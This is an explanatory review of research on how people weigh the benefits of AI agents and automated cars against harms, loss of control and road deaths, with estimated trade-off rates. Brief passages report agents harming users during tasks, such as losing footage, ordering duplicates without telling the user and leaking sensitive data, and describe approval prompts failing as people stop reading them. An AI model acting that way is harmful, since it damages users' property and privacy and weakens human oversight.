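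Some people who chose "None" may have refused whatever the benefit. Others may have seen little to gain, since the question promised no particular benefit. The survey also asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median answer was a one-off payment of $10, and 28.8 per cent of answers were zero, but someone who wouldn't pay for a service might still accept it free.

Wheeler and colleagues then looked at which characteristics were associated with wanting more automation, scored from 0 to 4. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a scale of 1 to 5, was associated with a score 0.47 higher. Each extra point of expected savings was associated with a score 0.074 higher, and each extra point of worry about a less fulfilling life with a score 0.077 lower. The researchers varied neither savings nor fulfilment, and people who already like an idea may expect it to save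 them money, so the last two figures don't show that people exchange savings for fulfilment at about one point for one. The privacy results show how such figures can mislead. After the researchers controlled for the other factors, worry about privacy had almost no relation to how much automation people wanted. Among those willing to pay something, people who worried more about privacy offered slightly more, presumably for reasons other than wanting to lose privacy.

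Wheeler and colleagues got the impression from free-text answers that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. The counts don't fully support this. Of 2,156 usable answers, about a quarter asked the AI both to help and to carry out the task itself, but only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide. The others may have taken that right for granted. People who wanted no automation at all weren't asked this question.

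### Work that people keep from a better machine

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley that tested whether people would withhold a task from AI whatever the benefit. The survey covered 2,357 American adults and 940 occupations. Participants rated each occupation they were given twice, first with AI as it is now and then with AI that does the job better than people and costs less. The share of occupations that the public supported handing to AI rose from 30 to 58 per cent.

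The public still ruled out automating about 12 per cent of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, according to the abstract reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). On a moral repugnance scale from 1 to 7, using AI scored 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 2.17 for file clerks. That leaves roughly 30 per cent of occupations that the public neither agreed to automate nor ruled out.

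This is the best evidence among the recent delegation studies for refusal regardless of benefit, because the answer stayed the same when the benefit increased. But the benefit increased only once, by an unspecified amount, so some people might accept if offered more. Participants also lost nothing by refusing. Psychologists who study such refusals have run into both problems. The figures are also averages of about 25 ratings per occupation (23,570 in total), so a job can be off limits on average even if several of the people who rated it would let a machine do it.

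Someone who objects to a robot priest probably objects even if the service goes perfectly. A penalty for side effects would not cover this objection because there is no damage to measure, so a designer would do better to keep a list of jobs the agent must not take on.

The results for the other occupations suggest that acceptance is conditional, but the survey doesn't show what changed people's minds. A better AI does more good and makes fewer mistakes, so people could have been responding to the larger benefit, the smaller expected harm, or both. Mistakes do seem to matter a great deal to workers. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an audit of 844 tasks at work, found that 28.0 per cent of the workers surveyed expressed worry or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of those, 45.0 per cent doubted that it was accurate or reliable, 23.0 per cent feared losing their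 jobs, and 16.3 per cent missed human qualities.

### Control against a better result

In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) separately varied the benefit of delegating and one drawback, loss of control. In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option promised a return of 3 or 21 per cent and either let the participant make the final decision or did not. Each participant saw one combination and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

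Raising the algorithm's return from 3 to 21 per cent moved the average rating 2.4 points in its favour. Leaving the final decision to the participant moved it by 0.5. If each percentage point of return counts equally, control over the decision was worth about

$$\frac{0.5}{2.4} \times 18 \approx 4$$

percentage points of return. The same calculation for the human expert gives about 6.

In an experiment about dating, 210 people chose between an algorithm and an expert who would pick a partner for them with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy. Control over the final decision changed the algorithm's rating by 1.7 points, while accuracy changed it by 1.3, so people cared more about having the final say than about 20 percentage points of accuracy. A trade-off measured in one area of life can't be carried over to another.

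Schaap and colleagues also repeated the investment experiment with real money, giving 210 people £1 each to invest. The promised return still had a large effect, but control no longer had a detectable effect. This fits the earlier finding that people hurt others for money more readily when the money is real. However, the two returns differed by only 18 pence, and losing control over £1 does people very little harm.

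On average, people gave weight to both control and results, and neither overrode the other. It is less clear whether individuals did so, because each participant made only one judgement.

### Accuracy against enjoyment

A more informative design varies both sides of the tradeoff over many levels and asks each person many questions. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) used this design in November 2026 in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*. In their first experiment, 200 Americans played a manager who had to give each of 63 projects to either a human worker or an AI. For each project, they saw how accurate the human would be compared with the AI, from 35 points worse to 35 points better, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 to 100.

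Lost enjoyment is a drawback of delegation that resembles a side effect but isn't one. A worker who would have liked the project misses out when the AI gets it, even if the AI does it perfectly and damages nothing. The experiment can show how people trade a better result against somebody's experience, but not how many minutes they would wait to keep a rug clean.

Collins and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the choices:

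$$P(\text{human}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_a \Delta + \beta_e E).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the human's accuracy minus the AI's, $E$ is the human's enjoyment of the project, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The constant $\beta_0$ captures any general preference for one kind of worker. The estimates were about 0.09 for $\beta_a$ and 0.03 for $\beta_e$, both clearly above zero.

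Suppose the AI is 10 points more accurate and the worker would enjoy the project as much as usual. If we leave out the constant, $z$ is −0.9, and the model predicts that 29 per cent of managers will choose the human. For an even split, the worker's enjoyment $E$ must satisfy $\beta_e E = 10\beta_a$. The ratio $\beta_a/\beta_e$ is 3.46 before rounding, so $E$ must be about 35 points. The managers therefore gave up about 0.29 points of accuracy for each point of enjoyment, which is their λ.

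| Projects | Enjoyment points that offset one accuracy point (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy points given up for 10 points of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| All, stakes not stated | 3.46 (3.11 to 3.87) | 2.9 |
| Less pleasant than usual work | 3.01 (2.69 to 3.41) | 3.3 |
| More pleasant than usual work | 4.05 (3.53 to 4.63) | 2.5 |
| Low stakes | 2.96 (2.77 to 3.16) | 3.4 |
| Medium stakes | 4.03 (3.78 to 4.30) | 2.5 |
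| High stakes | 6.11 (5.66 to 6.61) | 1.6 |

The second and third rows come from a version of the model that allows a different slope on each side of zero enjoyment. Managers gave up more accuracy to spare a worker an unpleasant project than to give one a pleasant project. Collins and colleagues compare this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more than an equal gain, although here the loss falls on someone else. In this experiment, managers have a reason to hand unpleasant work to the AI, since it isn't unpleasant for the AI. Delegation harms the worker when it takes away a pleasant project, which managers weighed less. If people treat side effects as they treat unpleasant work, a λ estimated from the pleasant extras they forgo will be too low.

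The last three rows come from a second experiment, in which 600 new participants saw each project labelled as low, medium or high stakes. λ roughly halved from low to high stakes. A point of accuracy is worth more on an important project, so λ could fall without the managers changing their minds about the worker. If we could measure the task by its results instead of accuracy points, λ might stay the same.

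Higher stakes made people more cautious with the household robots, because the robot could do more damage, but here they made people less concerned about the worker, because the project mattered more. A designer who wants λ to depend on the stakes therefore has to ask whether the task is more important or the possible harm is worse.

The design can also detect people who care only about accuracy. The smallest difference in accuracy was 5 points and the greatest enjoyment was 100, so a manager whose ratio is above 20 always chooses the more accurate worker unless the two are equally accurate. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, and at high stakes five of them chose the more accurate worker whenever accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. The average human ratio was 6.11, far below 20, so people as a group did not give accuracy strict priority.

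Some participants may still have applied a cap, since the model pools everyone's choices and can hide individual limits. Each participant answered 63 questions, so the individual records, which Collins and colleagues plan to release, might show who was weighing the trade-off and who was following a cutoff. The managers were also deciding for imaginary workers on imaginary projects, so they didn't have to fear dull work or a failed project.

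### What an approval reveals

People who use agents for their own work face real consequences, and they complain about both unintended harm and slowness. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* draws on 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews. In one case, an agent accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Another agent ordered two of an item without telling the user. Other people complained that agents were slow. One interviewee estimated that they were five to ten times slower than doing the job the usual way, partly because they constantly asked for confirmation. But these complaints came from different people about different tasks, and the researchers didn't ask how much extra waiting anyone would accept to avoid losing a recording.

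Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

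That may well be right, but it doesn't show that users have come to accept more harm. Those who had a bad experience may have left long before their 750th session. Most interruptions also seem to be about getting the task done. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Anthropic had its own model classify these reasons.

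Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an individual action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed. Users were therefore able to say no, and their approval of individual actions may not mean that they accepted the risk. Most of these requests are for routine, safe commands, and a person who has approved dozens of them may stop reading.

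An experiment in the same article supports this explanation. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The commands didn't become more useful as the session went on, so the testers were probably paying less attention. Anthropic was promoting an automatic check to replace most of these requests, and the testers, who had no code of their own to lose, may have been more careless than ordinary users. But the software developer Simon Willison, who is not promoting the feature, also thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe.

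A careful person can have good reasons to stop reading. Suppose a user believes that a share $p$ of requests are dangerous, and would give up $\lambda H$ minutes to prevent the damage from one of them. If it takes $c$ minutes to read a request properly, reading is worthwhile only when

$$p\lambda H > c.$$

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 10 seconds to read, reading them all is worthwhile only if the damage prevented is worth more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A user who would give up at most two hours to prevent that damage will approve the requests without reading them. This choice puts an upper bound on λ, but the bound depends on what the user believes about $p$, the probability that a request is dangerous. If $p$ is higher than the user thinks, a designer who calculates the bound from the true risk will set the penalty too low.

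Even people who read an agent's proposed action may approve it because they trust the agent too much. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people carried out six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, with an agent that wrote a plan and then followed it in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people fix poor plans and mistakes, but it didn't make them trust the agent more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled them.

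People who want to check an agent's work are not necessarily willing to trade task completion for safety. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred checking during the task to checking only at the end. Checking during the task also shortened it on average, because people caught mistakes before the agent built on them. Since participants gave up nothing for the extra safety, their preference does not show how much they would give up for it.

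Finally, users may not know that harm has occurred. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, then questioned 73 experienced users about them. Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. One of the failures they had encountered most often was an agent that keeps running without making progress, which anyone waiting for a result will eventually notice. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure that the fewest had encountered, but some participants who didn't report this may have had a password leak without finding out.

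## A Dutch experiment weighing road deaths against shorter journeys

The managers who divided projects between human workers and an AI could at worst give an imaginary person a dull day, but a self-driving car can kill people. In *Death by automation*, Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020) studied whether people mind a road death more when automation causes it. The choices they presented varied both deaths and travel time, so their estimates also imply how much travel time people would trade against a death, although they didn't need to calculate this to answer their question.

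### Policy packages for 2045

Participants imagined the Netherlands in 2045, with fully automated cars making up half the traffic and the government choosing a transport policy. The policy packages differed in four ways. Conventional cars would kill 250, 300, 350 or 400 people a year. Technical failures of automated cars, such as software bugs, would kill 50, 100, 150 or 200, and malicious acts, such as hacking the cars, would kill 0, 30, 60 or 90. The average car journey would be 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent shorter. Cost and feasibility were the same for every package.

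Each person chose among three packages six times. Huang and colleagues included travel time partly to discourage people from just adding up the deaths and picking the package with the fewest.

The researchers approached people near public car parks in The Hague and Delft in the spring of 2018 and collected 412 completed questionnaires. About 60 per cent of the participants were men, and about 60 per cent were highly educated. The researchers randomly assigned 197 people to experiment A and 215 to experiment B. The choices were the same in both, but the introductions differed. In experiment A, people read the actual figures for the time, which were about 600 deaths a year, all caused by conventional cars. In experiment B, they read a forecast for 2045 attributed to one of four experts, with 260 to 400 deaths from conventional cars, 80 to 170 from technical failures and 20 to 80 from misuse.

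### The model and its estimates

Huang and colleagues fitted a logit model that gives each package a value

$$V = \beta_c C + (1+w_t)\,\beta_c F + (1+w_m)\,\beta_c M + \beta_r R.$$

Here $C$, $F$ and $M$ are the yearly deaths from conventional cars, technical failures and misuse, and $R$ is the cut in travel time in percentage points. The coefficient $\beta_r$ is the value of one more percentage point off travel time, and $\beta_c$ is the value of one more death caused by a conventional car, which should be negative. The coefficients $w_t$ and $w_m$ are the extra weights on deaths caused by automated cars through technical failure and misuse, respectively. If $w_t$ is 0, a death from a technical failure counts the same as one caused by a conventional car, and if $w_t$ is 1, the death counts double. The probability that someone chooses package $i$ is $e^{V_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{V}$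 over the three packages.

| Coefficient (standard error) | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point off travel time, $\beta_r$ | 0.032 (0.004) | 0.016 (0.004) |
| One death from a conventional car, $\beta_c$ | −0.009 (0.001) | −0.008 (0.001) |
| Extra weight, technical failure, $w_t$ | 0.54 (0.12) | 0.12 (0.11) |
| Extra weight, misuse, $w_m$ | 1.22 (0.17) | 0.71 (0.16) |

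Three invented packages show how the model works with the estimates from experiment A.

| Package | Conventional | Technical failure | Misuse | Time cut | Value $V$ | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 30 | 0% | −4.24 | 27% |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 10% | −3.77 | 42% |
| 3 | 350 | 50 | 60 | 30% | −4.08 | 31% |

Package 1 has the fewest total deaths, with 380 compared with 400 and 460 for the other two. But the model predicts that package 2 will be the most popular, because it avoids deaths from hacking and shortens journeys a little.

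### The exchange rate between time and deaths

For a death caused by a conventional car in experiment A, the exchange rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{-\beta_c}{\beta_r} = \frac{0.009}{0.032} \approx 0.28$$

percentage points of travel time per death. Put the other way round, a one-point cut in travel time offsets about 3.6 deaths a year. Multiplying by the extra weights gives a λ of about 0.43 for a death from technical failure and 0.62 for one from misuse.

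The standard errors are about 7 per cent of $\beta_c$ and 13 per cent of $\beta_r$. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their ratio is about 15 per cent, which puts the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first λ at roughly 0.20 to 0.36. Huang and colleagues don't report how the errors are correlated, but the widest interval any correlation could produce is about 0.17 to 0.39. Rounding in the published coefficients adds a little more uncertainty.

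To get a λ for a single car from these figures, a designer has to assume how much people travel. Suppose 10 million people each spend half an hour a day in a car. One per cent of that time is about 18 million hours a year, so at 0.43 points per death, one death from technical failure counts as much as about 8 million hours of travel, or about 900 years. A car with this λ would delay a trip by nearly half a minute to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone.

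Probably no one choosing between the packages had 900 years in mind. The packages gave deaths as a national total but time as an average percentage, so a 10 per cent cut probably looked like three minutes off a half-hour drive. If people had seen the saving as 180 million hours a year, they might well have accepted more deaths for it. A λ from this experiment therefore depends on both how much people value the gain and how the question expressed it.

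The participants were also choosing a policy for the whole country, whereas economists more often infer the values of time and safety from choices people make for themselves. *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*, by Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, examines whether people trade time against safety differently when choosing for themselves than when choosing for the country. If they do, a trade-off rate from a vote on national policy could be wrong for a setting that car owners choose for their own trips.

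### Deaths caused by automation

In experiment A, 100 deaths from technical failures counted as much as 154 deaths caused by conventional cars, and 100 deaths from misuse as much as 222. An earlier Dutch survey found much larger ratios. For the master's thesis *The Social Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems*, Overakker (2017) asked 510 adults to vote for or against 12 possible futures with automated cars, where a vote against meant keeping the current system. One death from technical failure weighed as much as 4 deaths from human error, and one from misuse as much as 5.5.

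These factors depend on how many deaths human drivers already cause. In Overakker's best-fitting model, the loss from human-error deaths grows with the square of their number, so an additional death adds twice as much loss at 600 deaths as at 300. The factors of 4 and 5.5 use the average slope over that range. One death from technical failure therefore counts as about 6 human-error deaths when human error causes 300 deaths, and about 3 when it causes 600.

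Overakker also varied travel time, from 25 per cent shorter to 25 per cent longer, so the thesis contains its own exchange rates.

| λ, in percentage points of travel time per death | Conventional car or human error | Technical failure | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overakker | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Huang and colleagues, experiment A | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Huang and colleagues, experiment B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

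The two studies' results are closer in travel time than the factors of 4 and 1.5 suggest. To prevent a death from technical failure, Overakker's participants gave up about one and a half times as much travel time as people in experiment A. The rest of the gap arises because Overakker's participants gave up less time than people in experiment A to prevent a death from human error. The comparison is rough because the English version of Overakker's survey instructions says "travel costs" instead of "travel time", so some participants may have been weighing money.

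Huang and colleagues expected some difference because the studies used different designs and samples. It may matter that Overakker's participants compared each future with a present in which automated cars kill nobody, while those in the later study compared three futures that all included such deaths. For a designer, the factor matters whenever an agent can prevent harm by taking an action that might itself cause harm. For example, a car that swerves to save someone from a human driver's mistake might hit somebody else. If swerving saves two lives for each one it takes, the car should swerve with a factor of 1.5 but not with a factor of 4.

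### The effect of the current number of deaths

Participants were randomly assigned to an introduction, so the difference between experiments A and B is good evidence of the introductions' effect. When the introduction gave forecasts instead of current figures, the extra weight on deaths from technical failure fell from 54 per cent to 12 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra weight on deaths from misuse fell from 122 per cent to 71 per cent. Both drops are more than twice their standard errors.

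Huang and colleagues attribute this to a reference-level effect, in which a death weighs more when the number people take as normal is near zero. One explanation is that people notice changes in proportion to the starting level, so going from 0 deaths to 10 looks larger than going from 600 to 610. Another is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Every package lowers deaths from conventional cars below 600, which is a gain, and raises deaths from automated cars above zero, which is a loss.

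They also estimated how the weight changes with the reference level. In the full sample, the effect had the expected direction but was not significant. It became clear when they removed the 41 per cent of people in experiment B who said they had not considered the expert's forecast. In this smaller sample, a death from technical failure weighs 1.4 times as much as a conventional one when the reference level is zero, and the two weigh the same when it is about 100 a year. However, removing people because of what they said afterwards undoes the random assignment, and the analysis kept everyone in experiment A, including the 27 per cent who said they had not considered the current figures, so the plain comparison of the two experiments is stronger evidence.

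A manufacturer might measure λ before its cars are on the road, when they have killed nobody. If the reference-level effect carries over to real experience, people will give extra weight to deaths from technical failure at that point, and less extra weight later. A penalty fixed then would make the cars more reluctant to trade their own mistakes against human drivers' mistakes than people eventually want them to be.

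It is much less clear that the manufacturer would misjudge the exchange rate with travel time in the same direction. People in experiment B gave travel time only half the weight that people in experiment A did, a difference of nearly three standard errors. As a result, the λ for technical failure was 0.56 in B and 0.43 in A. The increase is within the margin of error, but there is no sign of a fall. Huang and colleagues did not look for reference effects on travel time, and it isn't obvious why travel time mattered less to people who read a forecast.

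Reading a forecast is also a poor substitute for living with a technology for years. Huang and colleagues note that media coverage and public debate may affect how people see the safety of automated cars in ways that statistics don't capture, and a real rise in deaths would bring much more of both. Hess and colleagues provide some evidence on the role of experience in their re-analysis of two Australian surveys about toll roads. In the first survey, 2 per cent of commuters and 8 per cent of other travellers chose their present trip every time. In the second, the figures were 18 and 21 per cent. Hess and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people in the second area having less experience of toll roads and so knowing less about their benefits. Inexperience may affect answers to early surveys about agents in the same way.

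Measuring λ again after deployment would deal with unfamiliarity, but λ may have fallen because people have got used to deaths. If the manufacturer then lowers the penalty to match, the cars will take more risks and kill more people, and λ may fall again. In the smaller sample, the estimated weight keeps falling as the forecast number of deaths rises, and drops to about three quarters of the weight for conventional deaths at 170 deaths a year, the highest forecast anyone read. A manufacturer should therefore not lower the penalty just because people have got used to the deaths.

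### People who always choose the fewest deaths

As with any logit model, estimating λ doesn't show that people were weighing, and the model's fit doesn't settle whether they were. In experiment A, the model typically gave the package a person chose a probability of about 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing at random. Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusions with models in which the weights vary between people, but these models still assume that everybody weighs.

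Participants can't all have simply picked the option with the fewest deaths, because travel time would then have had no effect on their choices and every death would have had the same weight. Overakker tested a model with a single weight for all deaths and found that it fitted much worse. But a sizeable minority could have followed this rule. If half the participants in experiment A had ignored travel time, the other half would have had to give it about twice the average weight, and their λ would be nearer 0.14 than 0.28.

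The first step in detecting such people is to count them. Hess and colleagues separate non-traders, who always choose the same option, from people who always choose the option that is best on one feature. When the options have no names, as here, someone who always chooses the first one is probably bored or has misunderstood the task, whereas always choosing the fewest deaths could reflect a real priority. In the invented example, someone who minimises total deaths chooses package 1, someone who refuses any death from hacking chooses package 2, and someone who cares only about time chooses package 3.

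The count of people who always chose the fewest deaths will include many who were weighing deaths against time, because the experiment offered only small time savings in return for more deaths. At the average rates in experiment A, the largest possible cut in travel time, 30 points, offsets about 107 conventional deaths, 69 deaths from technical failure or 48 from misuse, while the death totals of two packages could differ by as many as 390. In the example, anyone who counts all deaths equally and has a λ above 0.5, which isn't far from the average, chooses package 1. Cairns and van der Pol's proposal of further offers would help, since the researchers could ask these people again with larger cuts in travel time.

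We next work out how many people would choose the fewest deaths every time by chance. If the model predicts that an average person chooses the package with the fewest deaths 60 per cent of the time, the chance of doing so six times in a row is $0.6^6$, or 4.7 per cent. We should then expect about 19 such people among 412. A much larger number would suggest that some people have a strict priority or unusually strong weights. Rouwendal and de Blaeij (2004) made this kind of comparison on other survey data in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*. Many more people appeared to follow a strict order than the logit model predicted.

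They then added hidden groups of people with strict orders to the model. For the Dutch experiment, a simple version would suppose that a share $s$ of people always choose the fewest deaths and that the others follow the logit model. If $s$ is 10 per cent, the probability that someone with six such choices belongs to the strict group is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.047} \approx 0.70.$$

A single departure from the rule puts a person in the other group, so a version for real data should allow for occasional mistakes. It should also let the weights vary, as the model of the Danish travellers does. Sixteen choices would separate the groups much better than six.

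Hard limits are more difficult to find because every package included at least 50 deaths from technical failure, and people had to choose one of the three. Someone who would accept no such deaths had no way to say so. Misuse is the only cause of death with a level of zero, so the data could show a complete refusal only for misuse.

One way to look for a cap is to add a penalty that applies only above some number of deaths $m$. For $M$ deaths from misuse, the penalty would be $-k\max(0, M-m)$. If $k$ is very large, no cut in travel time on offer can make up for exceeding $m$, so $m$ acts as a hard cap. Overakker made a cruder check by testing whether people tolerate a few deaths from technical failure but strongly oppose many. In the best-fitting model, each such death was equally bad, so there was no sign of a common cap. However, individual caps at different levels could still average out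 to a straight-line relationship between deaths and disapproval, and the check could easily miss a bend in that line because it compared only 0, 40 and 80 deaths.

Another approach adds a fixed penalty that applies as soon as the objectionable feature appears. When Hess and colleagues did this for tolls in the second Australian survey, the estimated amount commuters would pay in tolls to save an hour of free-flowing travel rose from about 10 to 17 Australian dollars. Without the penalty, an objection to tolls in general had shown up in the model as extreme sensitivity to their price. Similarly, a general horror of hacked cars may be inflating the 122 per cent extra weight on each death from misuse.

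*Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) developed a related model for trades that people find morally wrong in themselves, such as exchanging friendship for money. In this model, an option can carry a penalty for involving such a trade, on top of the effect of the amounts traded. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to decisions about health. If road deaths carried a fixed penalty, people would refuse small time savings but accept large ones, so the penalty would be stricter than a weight alone but less strict than a cap.

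Overakker's survey did let people refuse automated cars. Overakker sorted the participants into three groups, and the most cautious, 16 per cent of the sample, mostly voted against the cars. The model predicted that only about 5 per cent of this group would accept them if deaths, travel time and emissions stayed as they were. Some may have had a hard limit, but others may have voted no every time in protest or to finish quickly. As a group, they still responded to travel time. Their λ for technical failure was about 1.1, compared with roughly 0.65 in the other two groups, though the estimate is rough because the group had only about 80 people.

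A version with five groups fitted better, but Overakker set it aside as too hard to interpret. In one group, about a fifth of the sample, travel time mattered a great deal, while none of the three kinds of death had a statistically clear effect. These people may have put the task first, or they may have ignored the deaths to make the survey easier.

Anyone can run these checks on the later experiment, because Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020) published the data from both A and B in *Supporting data for the paper*. The most useful first step would be to count the people who chose a package without deaths from hacking whenever one was available, even when another package had fewer deaths in total.

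## How safe a self-driving car must be before people accept it

The later Dutch experiment gave people no way to reject automated cars altogether. Other researchers have asked people directly how dangerous a self-driving car can be before they find it unacceptable. The best-known answer is that the car must be four to five times as safe as a human driver. This figure is an average over people who disagree widely, and no participant named it, so it isn't really a cap on harm.

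### The survey behind "four to five times as safe"

The figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China. One group of 239 rated the risks of traffic with human drivers, and the other 260 people rated the same risks in a future where self-driving cars provide everyday transport. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) reuses the answers and describes the method in detail.

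Participants first read how many people die on the roads in China, the United States and the world. They then considered a series of risks, ranging from one death a year for every 1,000 people to one for every 10 million. For each risk, they chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Only the last two counted as acceptance. Participants also rated risks per kilometre driven, with similar results.

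They then fitted a curve to the share of people, $Y$, who accepted each yearly risk, $X$:

$$Y_{\text{human}} = -0.535 - 0.079 \ln X, \qquad Y_{\text{self-driving}} = -0.539 - 0.072 \ln X.$$

According to the curve for self-driving cars, halving the risk leads another 5 per cent of people to accept them. The curves also give the risk that a chosen share of people would accept.

| Share who accept | Human drivers (deaths per million people a year) | Self-driving cars (deaths per million people a year) | Ratio |
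|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.030 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 0.048 | 0.0075 | 6.4 |

The "four to five times" figure comes from the mean of the six ratios, which is 4.7. That mean depends on which rows are included, because the ratio rises steadily down the table. The last two rows also rely on risks below one in 10 million, which nobody rated. Without those two rows, the mean is about 4.

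The table also shows that at about 2 deaths per million, half the participants accept human drivers and 40 per cent accept self-driving cars. Closing even this gap of 10 percentage points takes a fourfold cut in the risk from self-driving cars, because acceptance rises slowly as risk falls.

A minority who object to self-driving cars outright could produce the same gap. Suppose 80 per cent of people apply the same standard to both kinds of car, and 20 per cent reject self-driving cars at any risk. Acceptance of self-driving cars would then be 15, 30, 45 and 59 per cent at 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 deaths per million, close to the fitted curve's 12, 29, 46 and 62 per cent. Most people in that population would want a self-driving car to be as safe as a human driver and the rest would reject it outright, so nobody would require it to be four times as safe. The curves can't rule this out, because each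 participant rated only one kind of car. The individual answers would help, since they show how many people rejected every level of risk.

### Stated limits and everyday risks

Road crashes in China killed about 188 people per million a year, according to the World Health Organization estimate that Liu, Wang and Vincent use. That is about 90 times the risk that half the participants accepted from human drivers. The fitted curve implies that only about 14 per cent found the actual risk easy to accept. Most of the others presumably still travelled by road. Liu, Wang and Vincent explain that people have to tolerate a higher risk than they call acceptable to get the benefits of cars.

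If so, many of the answers don't describe hard limits. Someone who finds a risk "hard to accept" may still accept it for a large enough benefit, as would someone who treats harm as a weighted penalty. Only "never accept" resembles a hard limit, and the curves combine the two answers.

A car that met the supposed requirement by dividing the actual risk by 4.7 would still carry a risk of 40 deaths per million, a level that fewer than one in five participants would find easy to accept from self-driving cars. The figure has still come to be treated as a requirement. The press release about the study was headlined *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018). *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* (Filip, Capua and colleagues, 2022) cites a four- to fivefold reduction in risk as what respondents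 expect in its discussion of what society will accept, although it takes its own engineering target from railway practice.

Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a mean ratio of 5.5 for deaths. In another test, 120 Koreans considered a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk about as acceptable as another group found the risk of an average human-driven taxi (mean ratings of 4.61 and 4.62 out of 10). This only weakly supports a factor of five specifically, because the researchers didn't test a taxi three or ten times as safe, and a minority could still refuse the self-driving taxi even when the average ratings are equal.

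Their experiments with students suggest a reason for the demand. When a taxi driver and a self-driving car had the same stated safety, Chinese students trusted the car less (5.4 against 6.4 out of 10), and the difference in trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of its risk. People may want a wide safety margin because they doubt the safety claim, even if they don't care more about each death. A designer who raised λ to satisfy them would make the car more cautious to compensate for doubts that a good safety record might remove.

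### Caps and weights behind the same curve

Different caps on the risk of death can produce the Tianjin curve, just as different caps on dirty rug tiles produced a smooth acceptance curve earlier. Suppose six people each accept self-driving cars up to a fixed risk, with caps of 100, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 deaths per million people a year. Each tenfold fall in risk then leads one more person to accept the cars. That is 17 per cent of the group, almost exactly the slope of the fitted curve.

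Now replace them with six people who have weights. Self-driving cars would save each of them $G = 20$ hours a year, and each accepts the cars when

$$\lambda X \le G,$$

where $X$ is the risk in deaths per million and λ is the number of hours the person would give up to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. If their weights are 0.2, 2, 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 hours, they switch from refusal to acceptance at exactly the same risks as the people with caps.

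| Deaths per million people a year | Tianjin curve, self-driving cars | Six caps | Six weights, 20 hours saved | Six weights, 200 hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 29% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 46% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

As with the rug, only varying the benefit can show which of the two groups people belong to. Liu, Yang and Xu varied the risk but not the benefit, so their curve fits either group or a mixture of the two.

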